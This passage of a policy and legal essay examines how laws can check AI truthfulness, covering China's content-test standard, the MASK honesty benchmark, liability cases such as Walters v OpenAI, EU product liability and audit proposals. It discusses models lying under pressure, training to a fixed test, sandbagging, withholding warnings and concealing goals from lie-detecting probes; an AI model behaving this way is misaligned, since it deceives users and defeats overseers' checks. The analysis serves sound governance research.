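China softened its own rule three years before GSA did. An April 2023 draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, instead require providers to take effective measures, based on the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability. They also require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and they prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the national image.

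TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, set numerical requirements for these broad duties. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, developed from it. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but providers that need government clearance have a strong reason to follow it. The figures below come from the 2024 document, so a provider preparing a test today would need to check them against the current standard.

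The provider assembles a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Eight of the risks concern core socialist values, nine concern discrimination, and the others include commercial violations and infringements of people's rights. The provider also assembles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not refuse. The last group includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a model cannot pass by avoiding every sensitive subject.

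A test run might go as follows, with invented results:

| Questions | Number drawn | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General bank | 1,000 | At least 900 acceptable answers | 930 |
| Should refuse | 300 | At least 285 refusals | 288 |
| Should not refuse | 300 | At most 15 refusals | 12 |

The model passes all three parts. Its score of 93% is probably within about one percentage point of what it would get on the whole bank of 2,000 questions, because the test used 1,000 of them. The result is good evidence of how the model behaved on these questions at the time of the test.

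The overall score is much weaker evidence about any single risk. If the 1,000 questions were spread evenly over the 31 risks, each would have about 32, and a model could fail every question on three risks and still score about 90.3%. Only three of the risks are directly about falsehood or unreliability, and two of those concern services with special needs, such as medical information. The question bank must include at least 90 questions on these three risks combined, which is 4.5% of a bank of 2,000, so a model that got them all wrong could still score 95.5%.

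The standard enforces political censorship, so a pass partly measures how well a model complies with it. On censored subjects, a higher score may mean that the model is less informative. If a model had learned that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, it could lose marks for saying so and gain them for refusing to answer. The refusal would conceal what the model had learned without stating anything false.

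### Training to a fixed test

A developer that has the test questions can train its model on them, and under the 2024 document the provider has them because it writes the question bank. Further training might raise the share of acceptable answers to 99% on the bank but only 80% on new questions about the same subjects. The model would then score about 99% on a test drawn entirely from the bank. If a regulator replaced half of the questions with new ones, the score would fall to 89.5%, just below the pass mark. The 19-point gap between old and new questions would also suggest that the model had learned the test.

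A model that passes a test may have learned something other than the property the test is meant to measure. A model trained to refuse questions containing certain names can pass by reacting to the names, then answer when a user describes one of those people without naming them. Similarly, a model trained on an accuracy test could memorise that the deadline for one benefit is 30 June and still give outdated dates for every benefit the test left out.

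Repeated attempts can produce a false pass even if nobody trains on the questions. A model that gives acceptable answers to 88% of a very large question bank has only about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on 1,000 questions drawn from it at random. But if a developer tried 20 slightly different versions, each no better than the first, the chance that at least one would pass is more than 40%. An inspector should therefore ask for the failed runs as well as the successful one.

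The American rules have the same weakness when an agency accepts a vendor's score on a public benchmark. This is less of a problem when GSA runs its own assessments, as long as it keeps changing the questions.

### Testing beliefs and statements separately

All the tests so far compare a model's answers with a key or a list of limits. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI designed MASK, released in March 2025, to separate honesty from accuracy. Its creators keep some of its more than 1,500 scenarios private to make it harder to train models on the test.

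For each scenario, the tester first asks neutral questions to find out what the model believes. The tester then pressures the model to say something else, for example by giving it the job of defending a company's reputation, and compares its answers. In the benefits case, the model might answer "30 June" to several neutral questions, but give the deadline as 31 March when told to write to claimants on behalf of an agency that wants fewer claims. MASK would count that as a lie. If the model had also answered 31 March to the neutral questions, MASK would record an inaccurate belief and no lie.

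MASK found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Many leading models did well on ordinary truthfulness tests but lied readily under pressure. An agency that saw only an accuracy score would have missed this.

Evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief do not count as lies. If a model is evasive or inconsistent in 50 of 100 scenarios, honest in 25 and dishonest in 25, it avoids lying 75% of the time, but half of its clear answers are lies. A contract that set a minimum honesty score would have to specify which measure applies.

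American agencies could ask for MASK results now. The memo mentions honesty benchmarks, and MASK needs only a model's answers, so agencies could get results without the vendor handing over the model's weights. The results would be useful for assessing a model that summarises reports for officials who want a particular conclusion. They would be weak grounds for ending a contract, because a model may treat the test's pressure to lie as role-play, and its neutral answers may not reveal what it holds to be true.

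Chinese regulators could also run MASK, but it has a different purpose from their own test. A model that refused political questions could do well on both. A model that gave a true account when asked neutrally but the official account under pressure could meet the Chinese standard and still be scored as lying on MASK.

Training can also stop a model from lying while leaving its statement false. If a developer in either country trained a model to give the same false account in every context, its neutral answers would match its answers under pressure, and MASK would detect no dishonesty. Only an accuracy test could catch the falsehood. The agency can write the answer key for the benefits deadline from the published rule, but people disagree about the correct answers to the political questions that led to the American order.

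## Liability rules that do not ask what the system knew

Someone who misses a benefits deadline because a chatbot gave a government office the wrong date cannot sue under the American procurement order. They would need to use ordinary liability law, under which courts make one party compensate another for harm. Some of that law depends on what the responsible party knew, but the parts that depend only on how carefully it behaved or how safe its product was are much easier to apply to a model.

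### Whose knowledge counts

A man who sells a car with failing brakes and tells the buyer they are sound commits fraud if he knew about the fault, but usually not if he believed what he said. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious risk. In American defamation law, which deals with false statements that damage a reputation, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

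When a chatbot makes a false statement, a court could look for knowledge in the model, the company or the user. The model may have stored the correct information. The company's staff may know that the model makes errors of this kind, though none saw this one. The user may have reason to doubt the answer.

The model's knowledge is the hardest to prove, and it is unclear what legal effect proving it would have. A model has no assets to pay damages, so a court would have to attribute its knowledge to the company. Courts often do this with employees, who can tell a manager what they have learned, but a company's staff cannot look up a fact in a model's weights.

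### The programmer's knowledge in Quoine v B2C2

Courts faced a simpler version of this problem before chatbots became common. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal heard a dispute between two companies over 13 trades that their software had made without human involvement.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update a program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing orders, and over the next six days the offers on Quoine's exchange dwindled. Quoine's software then wrongly calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans, and bought Ethereum for them at the best price available.

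That price came from B2C2's trading software. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a default price of 10 bitcoins per unit of Ethereum for when the software had too few market prices. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoins, so B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for Ethereum worth about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore that defence depends on whether the other side knew of the mistake or, in some cases, ought to have known of it and acted unconscionably. The majority considered what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would accept his default price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake.

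The trial judge had found that Boonen set the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. The majority accepted this, so the defence failed and Quoine was in breach of contract. They also thought the customers had been mistaken only about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

Jonathan Mance, the one judge who dissented, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He found the answer obvious, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

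The majority limited their approach to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input and do only what the programmer has set them to do. A language model can also give the same answer every time, but nobody at the company wrote that answer. Boonen chose the number 10, but a court looking for a programmer's knowledge of the story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen was a murderer would find none, because nobody at OpenAI chose to describe him that way.

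The majority's approach would still apply to a company that learned of an error later. The majority counted what a programmer or operator learns after the program is written, if that person then leaves it running to take advantage of the mistake. By analogy, a developer who had received a complaint about a false accusation could no longer claim ignorance of it.

### The company's knowledge in Walters v OpenAI

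Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights commentator, sued OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he gave it, according to the ABA Journal, but after more requests it produced a summary saying that Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of this. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that the claim was false and never published it.

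Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025, for three independent reasons, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and ChatGPT's tendency to make errors, and he had seen its warnings.

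The second reason was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it knew ChatGPT could make mistakes. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for any error, "no matter the care it took" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). She also considered Walters a public figure, who would have to prove actual malice. Gibson Dunn (2025), which represented OpenAI, reports that he had no evidence that OpenAI itself knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The third reason was that he had no recoverable damages.

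None of these reasons depends on what ChatGPT had stored about Walters. If its weights had held an accurate account of the lawsuit, he would probably still have lost.

The ruling comes from a state trial court, so it does not bind other courts, and the facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI. If an employer had rejected a job applicant because of a similar answer, the employer would have believed the accusation and the applicant would have been harmed. The applicant would probably also be a private person, who can usually win an American defamation case by proving negligence.

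The warnings would be more controversial in such a case. Walters compared OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who first admits that a story may be untrue, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). He argued that libel law would be very different if disclaimers were enough to avoid liability. Disclaimers are weak protection for the people an answer describes, because only the reader sees them.

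### Judging conduct instead of intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that courts should not look for a mental state in an AI system. Current systems lack intentions in the human sense, so a rule that requires intention might leave nobody liable.

Ayres and Balkin think the best reason for the law to consider a defendant's state of mind is to protect human freedom. If speakers were liable for every honest error, some would avoid saying things that are true and valuable. But an AI program has no political liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit does not silence it. They therefore propose that the law presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do, and that it hold the people who design and use them to objective standards, such as reasonable care.

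In many areas, the law already holds people liable regardless of what they believed. A careless driver is liable for an accident even if he believed he was driving well. Ayres and Balkin add that a company should not owe less care because it has replaced a person with a program. If a human financial adviser owes clients the highest standard of care, a company that gives the same advice through a chatbot owes it too.

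For defamation, they would compare a chatbot to a badly designed product rather than to a careless journalist. The developer would have to take reasonable care in choosing training text, testing the model, filtering its output and updating it. It would also have to warn users, but a warning would not excuse a poor design. Under these rules, Walters would have had to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken but OpenAI did not. He might still have lost, but he would not have had to prove actual malice.

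Ayres and Balkin's argument is weakest on the risk that liability will suppress true speech. A program does not fear lawsuits, but the company that runs it may. To avoid liability for honest errors about politicians, a developer could make its chatbot refuse every question about a politician's criminal record, even when the answer is true and in the public interest. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not excuse a speaker who defames a public figure with actual malice merely because listeners want to hear the claim. That is a good answer for deliberate lies, but their proposal would also create liability for careless errors.

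### A system that withholds what it has

Objective standards also treat ignorance and concealment alike. Suppose two AI medical assistants each fail to warn a patient about a dangerous combination of drugs. One never learned of the danger, while the other did but omits the warning because its developer trained it on user ratings, and users rated answers with warnings lower. If two doctors had done this, a medical board might send the first for more training and ban the second from practising.

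The two assistants also need different repairs. More medical data would help the first but probably not the second, which might withhold warnings on other subjects too. If a court finds only that both products were unsafe, its judgment will not record this difference.

As an alternative, *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a set of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The law would do so only for particular purposes, without making the system a legal person. The paper cites experiments in which AI agents persisted in pursuing goals and developed strategies, and it applies the proposal to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider.

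Their approach could distinguish the two assistants, but a court would again face the problem of proving whether the second assistant withheld the warning or merely failed to recall it, as current models often do with facts they have stored. It seems better to compensate the patient without settling this, and to consider evidence of withholding when deciding on punishment or repairs. The company's files may also contain clearer evidence. If emails show that staff knew the ratings were suppressing warnings and released the assistant anyway, a court can find them reckless without examining the model.

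### California's bar on blaming the machine

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The developer of the second medical assistant could not escape liability by arguing that the model omitted the warning on its own.

AB 316 does not make the company automatically liable. The patient must still prove the rest of her case, such as negligence, and the company can argue that its system did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was at fault.

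A company could regain much of the defence that the law removed by arguing that nobody could have foreseen how its model would go wrong. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that courts should not accept this merely because the path to the harm was novel, complex or obscure. That seems right for the medical assistant, whose developer could easily predict that it would sometimes omit an interaction, even though the developer could not predict which one.

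### The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products, including software such as AI systems, so injured claimants will not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test does not depend on what the manufacturer or the model knew.

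The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, gives the original date of 9 December, which a correction in May 2026 changed to 8 December. The old directive covers only products placed on the market before 9 December, so under the original wording neither law would have covered products released on that day.

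Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and claimants sue under that law. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there cannot normally enforce the directive directly against a private company, but its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

According to the explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. OpenAI's disclaimers would therefore carry less weight than they did in Georgia. But the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help someone whose only injury was to their reputation.

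### A medical assistant that omits a warning

Suppose a company starts selling an AI medical assistant in Europe in March 2027 (the case and its figures are invented). A patient who takes simvastatin for high cholesterol receives a prescription for the antibiotic clarithromycin. She tells the assistant about both drugs and asks what she should know about the new one. It mentions nausea but not that taking the two drugs together can destroy muscle tissue. She takes both and suffers muscle and kidney damage. When her lawyer later asks the assistant whether the two drugs interact, it describes the danger correctly.

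To obtain further evidence under Article 9 of the European Union's directive, the patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. She has her medical records and a copy of the conversation. Her lawyer also asks the assistant each question 20 times. It gives the warning every time he asks about an interaction, but only three times when he uses the patient's wording. The records and these results should be enough to meet the requirement.

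The court must then require the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as test results and complaints. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees the documents. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. For example, the company might have to produce a table showing how often the assistant mentions each of 500 known interactions, instead of handing over a million lines of raw records.

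Under Article 10, the court presumes the product is defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but it has a strong reason to cooperate. The court also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, which is a more obvious malfunction than a fluent answer that leaves out one sentence.

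Even if the company discloses everything, the experts may still disagree about whether the assistant is defective. The court must then presume a defect if the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving one, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect is likely. The 17 omissions in 20 attempts would help her show that a defect is likely. Under Recital 48 of the European Union's text, she need not explain the system's specific characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove.

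Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. Muscle damage is a known result of this drug combination, so the presumption should apply. The company could rebut it by proving, for example, that her pharmacist had warned her and she took both drugs anyway. If the pharmacist had missed the interaction too, the company would still owe her full compensation.

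The company might argue that the answer was information, which the directive does not treat as a product. Recital 13 excludes the content of files such as e-books, so a misprint in a digital medical handbook would not be covered. But the recital also treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers and states that software can cause damage when it runs. The patient's case seems stronger because the assistant generated the answer from her own list of medicines, though the directive does not settle the point.

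The company could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Its own staff's knowledge is irrelevant. The defence should fail here, because testers could have found the problem by rewording the question. It would be stronger if the assistant had given the warning in every test and withheld it only from real users, because the lack of a reliable test for such behaviour would then protect the company.

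Even so, the company would have to show that no one could have discovered the defect at any time while the company controlled the product, including any period when it could still supply updates. Member states may also keep existing laws that rule out this defence, or may rule it out for specific types of product in the public interest. The outcome of a patient's claim could therefore depend on the country.

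The court does not have to decide whether the assistant forgot the interaction, withheld it or never learned it. The correct answer to the lawyer's question helps the patient by showing that the product could have given the warning, but she would have a good claim even if it could not have done so.

### What these rules cost

Compensation comes only after someone has suffered harm, and only if they realise what caused it. Suppose one in twenty injured patients wins a claim, and each receives €200,000, the full cost of the injury. The company then pays an average of €10,000 per injury. It would save money by not making a repair that costs €50,000 for each injury it prevents, even though the repair costs much less than the injury. And if a model helped someone cause a catastrophe, the damage could far exceed what its developer could pay, so duties that apply before any harm are still necessary.

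The rules on disclosure may also favour companies that test less, because Article 9 covers only evidence that a company has. A careful developer's table of 500 interactions could become the patient's best evidence, while a developer that never ran the tests would have nothing similar to disclose. The recitals partly correct this, because a court should presume a defect if a product lacks the legally required means of recording its operation.

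Careful developers may also pay for errors they could not reasonably have prevented. An assistant that omits a necessary warning in one of every 10,000 answers will do so 100 times in a million. If five of those omissions cause injuries that cost €200,000 each, the company owes €1 million, or €1 per answer. The European Union argues that liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. That is persuasive for injuries the product caused, because the company can spread the cost among its customers through its prices, which an injured patient cannot do.

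A presumption of defect is harder to justify when it makes a company pay for an injury that its product may not have caused. The developer would have to prove that its product was safe, and a clean test record may not be enough. Some companies might stop offering medical advice, or add so many warnings that patients no longer read them. Courts can reduce this risk by requiring good evidence that a defect is likely. A patient whose lawyer has asked the system the same question 20 times should have a much better chance than one with a single screenshot.

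## How to write a duty that can be checked

A court can award a patient compensation without finding out what an AI medical assistant had stored, because product liability depends on how safe the product was. Other duties depend on facts about a model that nobody can yet establish. The table compares these duties, and its last column shows who loses if the fact a duty depends on isn't proved.

| Law | What matters about the model | What would prove it | What counts in practice | Who loses if it stays unproved |
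|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Whether its abilities create an unacceptable risk | An upper limit on its abilities, including any it hides | State-of-the-art tests and the developer's report | The Commission, if it seeks a fine; under the Code, a developer that cannot justify a release |
| California's SB 53 | Whether the developer described its risks honestly, and whether it deceived the developer | Company files for the first; possibly the model's beliefs for the second | Published frameworks, summaries and incident reports | The state |
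| Copyright in Germany and the UK | Whether its weights contain a work | Extraction of a long, distinctive passage | Outputs from simple prompts, and expert evidence | The copyright owner |
| GDPR | Whether anyone could obtain personal data from it, and whether it describes people accurately | For anonymity, a negligible chance of extraction for every person | The developer's tests and records | The developer |
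| American procurement rules | Whether it is truthful | An answer key for accuracy; the model's beliefs for honesty | Model cards, test scores and, at GSA, reasonable efforts | Usually the agency, which has to find the error |
| China's content standard | Whether its answers and refusals are acceptable | Scores on a fair sample of questions | Scores on the provider's own question bank | The provider |
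| EU product liability | Whether it is as safe as people may expect | Repeated failures in ordinary use | The same, with help from legal presumptions | The injured person, until the court presumes a defect |

In practice, all seven rely on documents, the model's outputs, or both. None specifically requires the developer to supply evidence from inside the model, although the European Commission can look for it. Relying on documents and outputs causes little trouble when a single example is enough. A songwriter can extract the lyrics, and a patient's lawyer can show that the assistant leaves out the warning. Article 55 and the GDPR's test for anonymity are much harder to apply because they depend on the model not having something.

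The laws differ most in which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a tester tries 300 times to get a certain paragraph out of a model and fails. If the paragraph comes from a novel, the novelist has probably lost her copyright claim, but if it comes from her medical file, the same result is not enough for the developer to show that the model is anonymous. A legislature can therefore settle many disputes by choosing who loses, without waiting for better tests, though this does not reduce the uncertainty about what the model knows.

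China's standard comes closest to setting a duty that matches the evidence, because it defines compliance as a score. Officials can check the score without a theory of what the model knows, but they learn little beyond the score itself.

### Two surveys of existing rules

Seth and Sankarapu tried to measure this mismatch in May 2026. They started with their seventeen recent instruments and added four for comparison, including California's vetoed SB 1047 and the voluntary frameworks of AI companies. For each of the 21, they estimated how much access to a model the accepted evidence requires and how much access independent checkers can usually get. They call the difference the "audit gap". They rate an instrument green if checkers already have enough access, amber if a controlled arrangement could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access or tools that checkers do not yet use at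 scale.

The paper discusses seven instruments in detail and rates none of them green throughout. AI Verify, a testing scheme in Singapore, comes closest because it mostly covers properties that can be observed in outputs, such as robustness against specified inputs. The paper rates Article 55 amber and SB 53 red.

That contrast is open to question. Their table assigns both laws the same level of access, the model's behaviour plus documents, but their diagram puts SB 53's requirement deeper inside the model. They justify the red rating by reading SB 53 as requiring claims about matters such as hidden objectives. But SB 53 mainly requires a company to describe its assessments, which is far easier than proving that a model has no hidden objectives. They also write that the law has no civil penalties, but the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Their estimate of checkers'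 access is based on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, before the Commission could demand a model's weights.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the ratings involve judgement and that they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text. They also found that if the five most debatable amber ratings became green for simple claims, 17 of the 21 instruments would still have a gap for at least one type of claim. Both work at Lexsi Labs, a company laboratory in this field, which may benefit if governments ask for more internal tests. The ratings are best read as informed opinion, but the argument that outputs alone cannot reveal a well-hidden property does not depend on them.

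*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts individual provisions instead of rating whole instruments. It covers rules as of 30 July 2026 in places with no developer of the most powerful models, such as Brazil, Japan and the European Union. Of the 136 provisions it counts on evaluating and verifying models, only six are in binding law. Two of the six, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act, require the company that built the model to evaluate it. The abstract mentions only the European duty, so the Korean one may be less clear-cut.

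Ninety of the 136 provisions involve self-assessment, while thirty allow assessment by an independent third party (some offer both). Most provisions that name a type of test do not specify the questions or the result that counts as failure. New South Wales, for example, requires its agencies to use a framework in which officials must say whether a system exhibits deception, collusion or self-preservation. These officials face the same problem as the researchers who build lie detectors.

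Enforcement provisions are just as sparse. Of 39 absolute bans on some use or ability of AI, 27 include no means of detecting a breach. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. These counts reflect how much text each government has written, and Schwab and colleagues warn that they do not measure how strong the duties are or what happens in practice.

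### A bounded claim

Suppose a legislature wants to keep a model off the market if it would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The most direct way to make this checkable is to name the test, the size of the sample and the permitted error:

> The provider shall not release a model that gives usable instructions in reply to more than 4 of 1,000 requests. The inspector shall draw the requests at random from the official set and send each one once, under the settings users will have.

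A model that would comply with 1% of such requests has about a 3% chance of passing, so an inspector can be more than 95% confident that a model that passes has a rate below 1%. But a model with a true rate of 0.5%, half of what the legislature would tolerate, would pass only about 44% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a rate of about 0.2%. A larger sample would reduce these unfair failures but cost more. Legislators should consider both kinds of error when they choose the figures.

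Existing laws often leave such choices open. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that assesses whether people can repay a loan. Article 15 requires these systems to have "appropriate levels" of robustness but doesn't give a number. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) wrote 43 checks for the high-risk rules that a computer can run before and after a system goes into use. Each check relies on a stated threshold, with a recorded reason for choosing it. For robustness, they derive the threshold from the provider's documented results and a minimum based on the state of the art.

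When the checks were tried on two business systems, the software found everything an expert's manual audit had found, with about 75% less labour. This shows that software can take over much of an auditor's routine work, but both the software and the expert may have missed the same properties.

A clause should also specify when to repeat a test. In one example, a bank's chatbot passes its assessment, and three weeks later the bank rebuilds the collection of documents that the chatbot searches. The share of answers with invented content rises from 4% to 9%, but the chatbot is not reassessed because the model's weights have not changed. A clause that required a new test only after changes to the weights would not cover this case.

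A bounded claim fails when the test does not represent what the legislature cares about. The sample clause does not limit what the model's weights hold. A more exact clause also makes it easier for a developer to train only for that test.

### A duty of procedure

Legislators can avoid judging the model by requiring the company to do certain work and keep records of it:

> Before release, the provider shall test the model on the listed subjects with its refusals removed. It shall spend at least 200 hours of expert work on bringing out the model's abilities, and shall keep every transcript, including those of failed runs, for ten years.

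An inspector can check all of this from timesheets, contracts and files. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) offer a way to break down a broad duty like this. They sort the high-risk rules into eleven groups of requirements and list methods for verifying each one. They label each method as a control, which concerns how an organisation works, or a test, which measures how a system behaves, and record whether the method applies to the data, the model, the company's processes or the finished product.

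Every method listed for human oversight is a control, such as confirming that an operator can take over or that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. The methods for robustness include several tests, but some of these also concern procedure. Under the red-teaming entry, for example, the assessor examines whether the company carried out adversarial testing. An assessor could complete that check without running an attack or setting a limit on how many may succeed.

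The main weakness of a procedural duty is that a company can fulfil it and still release a dangerous model. If the law requires 200 hours of work to bring out a model's abilities, a company complies even if it misses one that an attacker could find in 300. The company could also spend those hours on methods it expects to find nothing. A legislature can limit this by letting the authority choose some of the methods, but a record of effort still does not prove what the model can or cannot do.

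A testing procedure is still worth requiring because the transcripts from it would show whether a developer reported only its best run, and because later investigators could examine them with better tools.

### Access for auditors, with internal evidence

Another option is to let somebody independent look inside the model:

> The provider shall give an assessor chosen by the authority at least 20 working days of access to the model's weights and internal activity. The assessor shall publish a verdict on every test, including any of the provider's results that it could not reproduce.

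Seth and Sankarapu propose a more specific version, to begin as a voluntary trial. The developer would make a claim in a fixed form, for example that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Alongside ordinary test scores, it would supply three pieces of internal evidence:

- a probe that detects from the model's internal activity whether a request is of the dangerous kind
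- an experiment that identifies which components produce the refusal, by interfering with them and checking that the model refuses less often
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that this training created the mechanism

The checker would reproduce each result inside a sealed computing environment, so the weights would never leave it. Someone other than the developer would set the minimum scores in advance, and the checker would publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the evidence. In this proposal, a developer's Article 55 submission could by 2028 include a machine-readable certificate based on a 72-hour audit. The certificate would report the probe's score, the size of the effect in the second experiment, and a digital fingerprint of the environment.

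They propose requiring the probe to reach an AUROC of at least 0.95, which means it ranks a random case of what it is meant to detect above a random other case at least 95% of the time. They base this minimum on the AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in a study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Cooney and colleagues corrected the same study's detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

The correction concerned the alarm threshold, which does not affect AUROC, so it does not refute the certificate's minimum. But it shows that a probe with an excellent AUROC can still miss about a quarter of lies once someone sets a threshold. The same probe's AUROC was only 0.75 on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, so it would not have qualified. A certificate should therefore also report how many cases the probe catches at a stated false-alarm rate, on models not used to develop it.

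The minimum also comes from a different task. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues were detecting deceptive answers, while the first piece of evidence concerns whether a model recognises a dangerous request. A high score on one task is weak evidence of a high score on the other.

A more serious limitation is that all the evidence supports claims that something is present in a model. It could show that a model has a working mechanism for refusing, which would be useful, but the model would still have the knowledge it refuses to share. A certificate of this kind would not show that the model lacks a dangerous ability or a hidden objective, and this is where Seth and Sankarapu find the largest gap. They concede that "the probe reproduced" must not come to mean "the property is verified", and that a developer might train a model to produce the expected internal pattern without using it.

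Model size is a practical obstacle to testing. They consider probes and small versions of the second experiment feasible in a sealed environment for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but full versions for models with more than 405 billion remain an aspiration. If the trial doesn't produce reproducible evidence, they advise governments to narrow the claims developers are asked to prove. Narrowing those claims seems sensible even before a trial.

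### A validity case

The "validity case" that Mukundan and colleagues propose starts from the decision that somebody wants to make. An institution has to write down the claim behind the decision, the evidence for it and the assumptions that connect them. An assessor then decides how far anyone may rely on the claim. They designed it for claims about people, so using it for claims about a model is an extension. It could read:

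> A provider may rely on a claim that a model lacks an ability only for the versions and uses for which the assessor finds the evidence sufficient. If the model might have concealed the ability, the provider may release the model only under conditions that would be acceptable whether or not it has the ability.

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen, because it solved only a third of a set of written laboratory problems. The assessor would first ask whether written problems measure the help an amateur needs. For example, an amateur may need to find out why a culture died, which the problems might not cover. The assessor would then look for other explanations of the low score, such as poor prompts or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), and check whether the tested version had the same tools as the one on sale. The developer's case would also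 name who has to answer a challenge and which changes require a new assessment.

Mukundan and colleagues describe four possible findings. Applied to this developer, they would work as follows:

| Finding | What would follow |
|---|---|
| The claim has no clear meaning, because nobody has defined "help" | The developer rewrites or withdraws it |
| The claim is clear but the evidence is too weak | The developer gathers more, narrows the use or waits |
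| The evidence supports a limited use | The authority permits that use, with monitoring |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | The authority suspends reliance on it and reviews earlier decisions |

An assessor can make some decisions without settling what the model knows. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the same action would be justified under every explanation that the evidence leaves open. The model in the example may lack the ability or may be hiding it. In either case, the developer might acceptably offer it to a few vetted laboratories, with a separate system monitoring every request. Publishing its weights would be acceptable only if it lacks the ability, because nobody could take them back. The assessor could therefore allow the limited access but refuse publication.

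This flexibility means there is no universal pass mark, so two competent assessors may reach different findings on the same file, and a developer cannot be sure in advance how much evidence is enough. An assessor under political or commercial pressure could also accept almost any evidence as sufficient. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a completed template provides no assurance by itself, and that someone still has to test whether the procedure improves decisions.

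### Review clauses

Any test that a legislature names today may soon be out of date. A state-of-the-art clause leaves the parties to argue afterwards about which method was best on the day. A review clause instead keeps an official test in force until a stated event requires the authority to reconsider it:

> The authority shall review the official tests every year. It shall also review a test within 90 days if two independent teams report that another method catches at least ten percentage points more known cases without raising more false alarms. A new test applies only to assessments that begin at least 60 days after the authority publishes it.

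Developers would always know which test applied to them. The authority would have to respond to progress, but a single promising paper would not change the rules.

Research on lie detectors shows why both protections matter. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide a belief or a goal and found that probes did poorly on them. In October 2026, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues) reported that probes with a more elaborate design and far more training data worked well on such models. In one experiment, two models gave the same denial of having a certain goal, but one of them did have it. With the chain of thought removed, the new probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

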